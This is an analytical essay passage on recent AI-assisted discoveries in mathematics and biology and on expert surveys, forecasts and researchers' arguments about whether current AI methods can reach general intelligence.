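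A new concept may also appear only when people tidy up a proof. The November rewrite shortened the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200, though much of this may have come from removing repetition. DreamCoder's standard for a concept was that storing it should make many solutions shorter. An idea from the Riemann proof would meet that standard if it also shortened the proofs of other theorems. There are early signs that the method, at least, is reusable. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended it within ten days to an analogous hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

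Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for the first proof of a theorem and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a proof and eventually finding the right one. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he called finding the right proof the most valuable part of the process. If he is correct, the originality of the Riemann proof will depend partly on how people and machines digest it over the next few years.

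De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* defines a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By that definition, 17 million lines of unread code do not qualify. But under either definition, Alpöge and Claude have shown that the zeros are where Riemann thought they were. The argument is more persuasive as a point about explanation. Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit gave other physicists a concept they could use themselves, but number theorists have not yet gained one from this proof.

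Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played move 37 where experts thought it made no sense. The move turned out to be strong, and professionals went on to study the program's games for new ideas. The comparison would be apt if mathematicians came to use a chain of √x theta lifts as readily as Go professionals turned to AlphaGo's games, but they are still working out why the chain works.

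### A definition that nobody has seen

In November Alpöge thought that the right concepts were still missing. He took any real difficulty in mathematics as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment" (quoted by McBurnett). On 7 December he announced that he and Claude had settled a long list of major problems in number theory, and said that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition".

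One problem on the list is the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. For 1 + 8 = 9, the different primes that divide the three numbers are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is less than 9. The conjecture is that c rarely exceeds this product by much. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, c is larger than the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

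A definition that made progress possible on many old problems at once would be a new concept in the full sense, like Einstein's use of curvature. But Lausson reports in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »* (2026) that Alpöge published 41 files of statements without proofs, and Woit writes in *The Singularity* (2026) that he could not find the definition in any form.

Replying to Woit, the number theorist Yiannis Sakellaridis guessed that it might be a version of an object called a shtuka. Mathematicians have used shtukas to prove many similar results in a simpler setting, and Peter Scholze and others have worked towards a version for ordinary numbers. Sakellaridis thought that if most of the other results followed from that, AI would still be very far from doing research by itself. Woit replied that if AI agents had found fundamental definitions that Scholze and his collaborators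 could not, it would be the start of a new era.

The two agree that the answer depends on whether the definition departs from what people had already outlined. Someone would also have to establish whether Alpöge or Claude thought of it. The announcement resolves neither question, so it is not yet evidence of a machine forming a new concept, though it could still be the most important case of the year.

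### An enzyme system without a function

Empirical science has produced fewer such cases, and the best-known one is unfinished. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that stores pieces of viral DNA from earlier attacks and uses enzymes to cut up any virus that matches. Biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

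The history of CRISPR shows how far such a discovery can be from a law or a concept. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan found a strange repeating pattern in the DNA of a gut bacterium and did not know what it was for. Francisco Mojica in Spain later noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, and in 2005 he proposed that they were a kind of immune memory. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, twenty years after the first observation.

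As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does either. The agents had got a little further than Ishino, because they could recognise that it resembled something known. But people had already created the category of CRISPR-like systems, and nobody had yet hypothesised what the new system is for, as Mojica did for CRISPR.

It is also unclear how much the agents found by themselves. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that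 its biology team has no access to them.

As with Navier–Stokes, it is still unclear who told the machine where to look. This was clear for earlier programs such as BACON and Adam because their designers published the whole set-up. It is much harder to tell what a model started with when it was trained on most of the scientific literature and thousands of scientists consult it about unpublished work.

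AI does far better in science when the question is fully specified. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, of the kind that typically take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

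In LongChang, which gives the model no question to answer, the same model made a discovery in only 7 of 42 runs. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Still, one would expect such a gap if the main obstacle were now deciding what to calculate rather than the calculation itself.

### Counting the failures

The number of attempts is known for TheoPhysEval but not for any of the discoveries. According to De Toffoli and Duede, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in October. The success rate would be remarkable if its systems had tried 400 problems to get them, but only around one in a hundred if they had tried 40,000. The solutions and their effect on mathematics would be the same in both cases, but someone who wanted to know whether the method would work on a particular new problem would need the success rate.

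In August Anthropic described Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page manuscript claiming to prove the hypothesis came to public attention on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, and McBurnett reports that they found 293 false statements and one essential step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

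Selective reporting is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis than for the other results. A company that tries many problems and publishes its successes will seem to have chosen well, whichever ones it solves. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as the one to watch. A single lucky run is an unlikely explanation for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because models from two rival companies refuted it in the same month.

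No AI system in these cases noticed something unexpected without a prompt and explained it with a law or concept that scientists then adopted. The mathematical questions were already famous, and the agents that found the enzyme system were searching databases for something new. The closest thing to an unprompted discovery came in August, when Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but, while trying, improved on an earlier, weaker result that nobody had asked it to work on. It offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

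## Surveys, forecasts and expert positions on current methods

Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to strong AI, even though AI systems built with these methods have found proofs that leading mathematicians thought were decades away. Surveys show roughly how common this doubt is, and old forecasts show how well experts predict progress. The researchers' reasons for doubt are more informative because experiments can test them.

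### What three surveys asked

The most quoted figure comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76% of respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies.

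The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose the topic of robots and other AI with a body. The question was also about scaling alone, so someone who thought current methods needed just one more idea could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters,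 who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Newspapers tend to leave out the assumption that AGI will eventually be built. If the overall chance of AGI is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. By the same arithmetic, it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some time after 2050. These estimates are rough because the medians come from separate questions.

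The Forecasting Research Institute often asks for predictions of what its panel will say, which are easy to mistake for predictions of the events themselves. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one such prediction as the probability of the event, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. The panel is also broader than the term "AI experts" suggests. In a 2025 survey, the institute's experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

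In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and the American public when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part, and the public figure excludes people who answered "don't know". The public figure rose to 44% when the pollster repeated the question in September.

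Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, so they may know something the public doesn't. They also work for a company that benefits if the forecast is believed, and the survey can't separate the two influences. Also, a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have to be a new law or concept. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes but doesn't provide a law about them.

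### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
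| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

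The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a forecast of 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

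Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this miss alone would prove little. The other misses in the table are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because generally faster progress would have caused all of them. Progress also happened to speed up during Todd's period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that most of the medians were close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 points too low.

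Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it much later predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. Their disagreement is therefore about something these benchmarks don't measure, and a forecaster's accuracy in predicting next year's scores is weak evidence for their view on whether current methods lead to strong AI.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier assessment, was more favorable to the experts. It revisited a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and it judged their timing "just right".

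Small changes in the wording of survey questions can move forecasts by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. People are also too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked respondents for ranges they were 90% confident in. The ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

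Survey dates are therefore weak evidence. The direction of the recent errors is more informative, and it is evidence against treating the median of 2050 as cautious. But none of the three surveys included a question about whether a machine could notice an anomaly by itself and explain it with a new concept, which a physicist can be in the top 10% of the profession without ever doing.

### LeCun: predicting text does not give a world model

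Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and most of what a child sees is not in any book.

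He also argues that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens has no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

LeCun's alternative is a network called a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network turns a video clip into a list of numbers that summarises it. Another part predicts the summary of the hidden or future parts of the clip. The network doesn't have to predict every pixel, so its summaries can leave out details such as the movement of individual leaves. It could also make its predictions trivially correct by giving every clip the same summary, so the designers have to add something that prevents this.

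Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the best evidence for the approach. LeCun and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the model searched for movements whose predicted result had an internal representation similar to that of the picture. Robot arms controlled this way picked up and placed new objects in unfamiliar laboratories in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. LeCun left Meta soon afterwards to found a company that develops world models.

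In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. This prediction failed within about a year, when OpenAI's language models answered such questions correctly. The argument about errors depends on each error being permanent, but models now correct their own errors, and a proof checker such as Lean shows them where they went wrong.

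LeCun could answer that mathematics and programming consist of symbols, so success there is little evidence of ability in the physical world. The DiscoverPhysics results partly support him, because the leading models never hypothesized the invisible particles. But those models received positions and velocities as numbers, so it isn't clear that more video would have helped. Networks of LeCun's kind also have yet to discover a law of physics. AAAI takes the more moderate view that having a body is enough for learning and revising causal models but isn't strictly necessary.

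### Sutton: learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, objects to training by imitation rather than to training on text. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. An unexpected outcome doesn't change the model.

His own method, temporal-difference learning, treats surprise as the thing to learn from. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 60%, and after the opponent's reply it estimates 40%. The difference of −20 percentage points is the error, and the program moves its estimate for the earlier position by a fraction of it, say a tenth, to 58%. In general the error is

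δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value it gave the earlier situation, V(s′) is the value of the new one, r is any reward received on the way, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. No person has to supply the right answer, because the next situation corrects the previous estimate.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver cited AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a proof checker. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules.

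These examples are also the main reply to Sutton. Reinforcement learning already lets language models learn from the results of their own attempts, and pretraining on text makes this practical. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, and without an occasional success it would have nothing to learn from.

Sutton's criticism is still accurate about what happens after training. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can revise its notes when a prediction fails, but its weights stay the same.

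### Marcus and Chollet: symbols and search

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need built-in machinery for handling symbols. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 1010 become 1010 and 1100 become 1100 conclude that the output equals the input. When Marcus gave the network 1111, it tended to output 1110.

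This happened because each output digit had its own weights. The last digit had always been 0 in training, and nothing the network learned about the other digits carried over to it. A rule such as "output = input" contains a variable, which stands for any value, including ones the learner hasn't seen.

Transformers avoid much of this problem by applying the same weights at every position, which is why language models can repeat a word they have never seen. Marcus now sees support for his view in the game rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote down, because he had said AI needed symbolic models of this kind. But nobody built those symbols into the network. It learned to write programs by training on human text and through reinforcement learning, and strong models also play well when the rules are written in ordinary words. The success is better evidence for Marcus's claim that symbols are useful than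 for his claim that designers must put them in.

Marcus's forecasts have done less well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics that followed, and Todd recalls that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

In a related view, François Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One compares things by degree, as in judging that two faces look alike, and deep learning does this well. The other compares structures exactly, as in seeing that two programs do the same thing, and it requires a search through discrete possibilities. He wants deep learning to guide the search, which is roughly how DreamCoder works. In January 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to develop the idea.

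Chollet had expected language models to make little progress on his puzzles, but when OpenAI's o3 solved most of them in December 2024, he called the result a surprising and important advance. He suggested that o3 was searching for programs, written as chains of reasoning in ordinary language, but OpenAI's researchers described it as simply a language model trained by reinforcement learning. By August 2025 Chollet had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from ten years to about five.

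Both descriptions may be true. A model that tries an approach, notices that it fails and tries another is carrying out a search, even if nobody programmed one. Chollet's position is therefore hard to refute, because he can count any success as program search. It becomes testable when he claims that an explicit search needs far fewer examples or much less computing. AlexNot's very low cost per puzzle supports that claim, although people had supplied its bias.

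### Continual learning

Patel made the best-known case for continual learning in a June 2025 essay. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He argued that no notes would be good enough, and that human employees are valuable mainly because they improve over months, while a model starts each session where it started the last one.

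*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and many others, measures the gap between current AI and human intelligence. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on a standard psychological theory, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Continuing to train a network is not enough to solve the problem. A network that learns a new task by changing its weights tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of photograph. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, no better than that of a model with no hidden layers. They prevented the decline by continually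 resetting a few of the least useful parts of the network to random values.

The usual reply is that notes and long inputs are enough. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning might take AI most of the way without continual learning, though Anthropic was working on continual learning too. Harnesses that keep an agent's notes and reasoning have since raised scores considerably. Scientists also rely on written records, as Einstein did during his eight years of work on gravitation.

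DreamCoder stored each new concept in a library and also retrained its network to recognise when the concept might help. An agent with fixed weights that keeps notes has only the library. It can look up a concept if something reminds it to, but using the concept many times doesn't make it any quicker to see where else it applies. Repeated exposure in training doesn't guarantee this recognition either. The models that failed to suspect unseen particles knew about dark matter and had read about it thousands of times.

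Hassabis stands between the critics and the optimists. In late 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, and that scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and perhaps all of it. In January 2026 he thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, and he has named continual learning as one of the gaps. He puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

### The case that current methods will suffice

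The case for scaling began with measurements. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that their average surprisal per token followed a simple formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Both fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow, so developers can predict the benefit of a larger model before building it. But halving the first fraction takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. The computation required grows with the product of the two, so halving both fractions takes about 90 times as much computation.

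The formula predicts surprisal, and low surprisal does not guarantee discoveries. For example, the networks that predicted orbits almost perfectly did so without using Newton's law. But optimists no longer rely on pretraining alone. Todd lists four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and better software around the model. In March 2025 he argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

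Experts remain divided even on scaling. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 of them who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Only a few actors, said 46%, while 54% expected dozens of countries and other groups, with hardly anyone in between. CFR suggests that the first group expects scaling to keep working, which would keep AI expensive, and the second expects new ideas to make it cheap.

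Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was one of its leading advocates of scaling. But in November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise dramatically worse than people.

Another argument for optimism requires only that current methods be good enough to help find better ones. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. If he is right, AI may itself find what LeCun or Sutton thinks current methods lack.

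The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that project researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Todd says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of very rapid progress.

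Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, not just writing code, and people have made that decision for discovery programs from BACON onwards. AI research has an advantage over physics here, because an experiment on a small network takes hours and gives a numerical result. If models can learn to choose good questions, they will probably do so first in AI research.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

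Some researchers think the argument is out of date because AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both then at Google, made this case in 2023. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose.

In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that general intelligence means sufficient breadth and depth of ability. They also argued that nobody requires perfection or a revolutionary discovery before calling a person intelligent.

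That standard is lower than the full range of human ability, which includes rare discoveries and things nearly everyone does, such as learning a job over several months. An existing system could therefore meet Chen and colleagues' standard and still fail Hassabis's test and Patel's.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it matters little whether an AI system is labelled AGI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their view that AI is like earlier technologies and that its effects arrive as people find uses for it and adapt their institutions. In another essay from the same year, they argue that AGI is not a milestone because reaching it would not lead to abrupt change.

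### What "current methods" now means

The critics' main arguments took shape when a language model was a much simpler thing than it is now:

| | ChatGPT in late 2022 | Leading systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Predicting text, then tuning to people's preferences | Also large-scale reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade |
| Reasoning before an answer | None, unless written as part of the answer | Up to hours |
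| Tools | None | Running programs, searching, checking proofs |
| Memory | The recent conversation | Notes, files and preserved reasoning |
| Number working together | One | Up to thousands |
| Weights during use | Fixed | Normally fixed |

How accurate the 76% in the AAAI survey have been depends on which column "current approaches" refers to. The survey accompanied work that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, while methods were changing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was close to a pure test of scaling the older method. It was far larger than its predecessors but did no extended reasoning, and it solved only about 10% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which did reason at length, had already done far better, helped by training on the public puzzles.

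Critics who said that predicting text would not be enough therefore have some support, since developers added most of the items in the right-hand column because text prediction alone fell short. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings that the AAAI panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. Harnesses now partly make up for the weaknesses in planning and memory, but the models' weights still don't change during use. There is less support for critics who said that neural networks were the wrong foundation, because every system in the right-hand column is still a network first trained to predict text.
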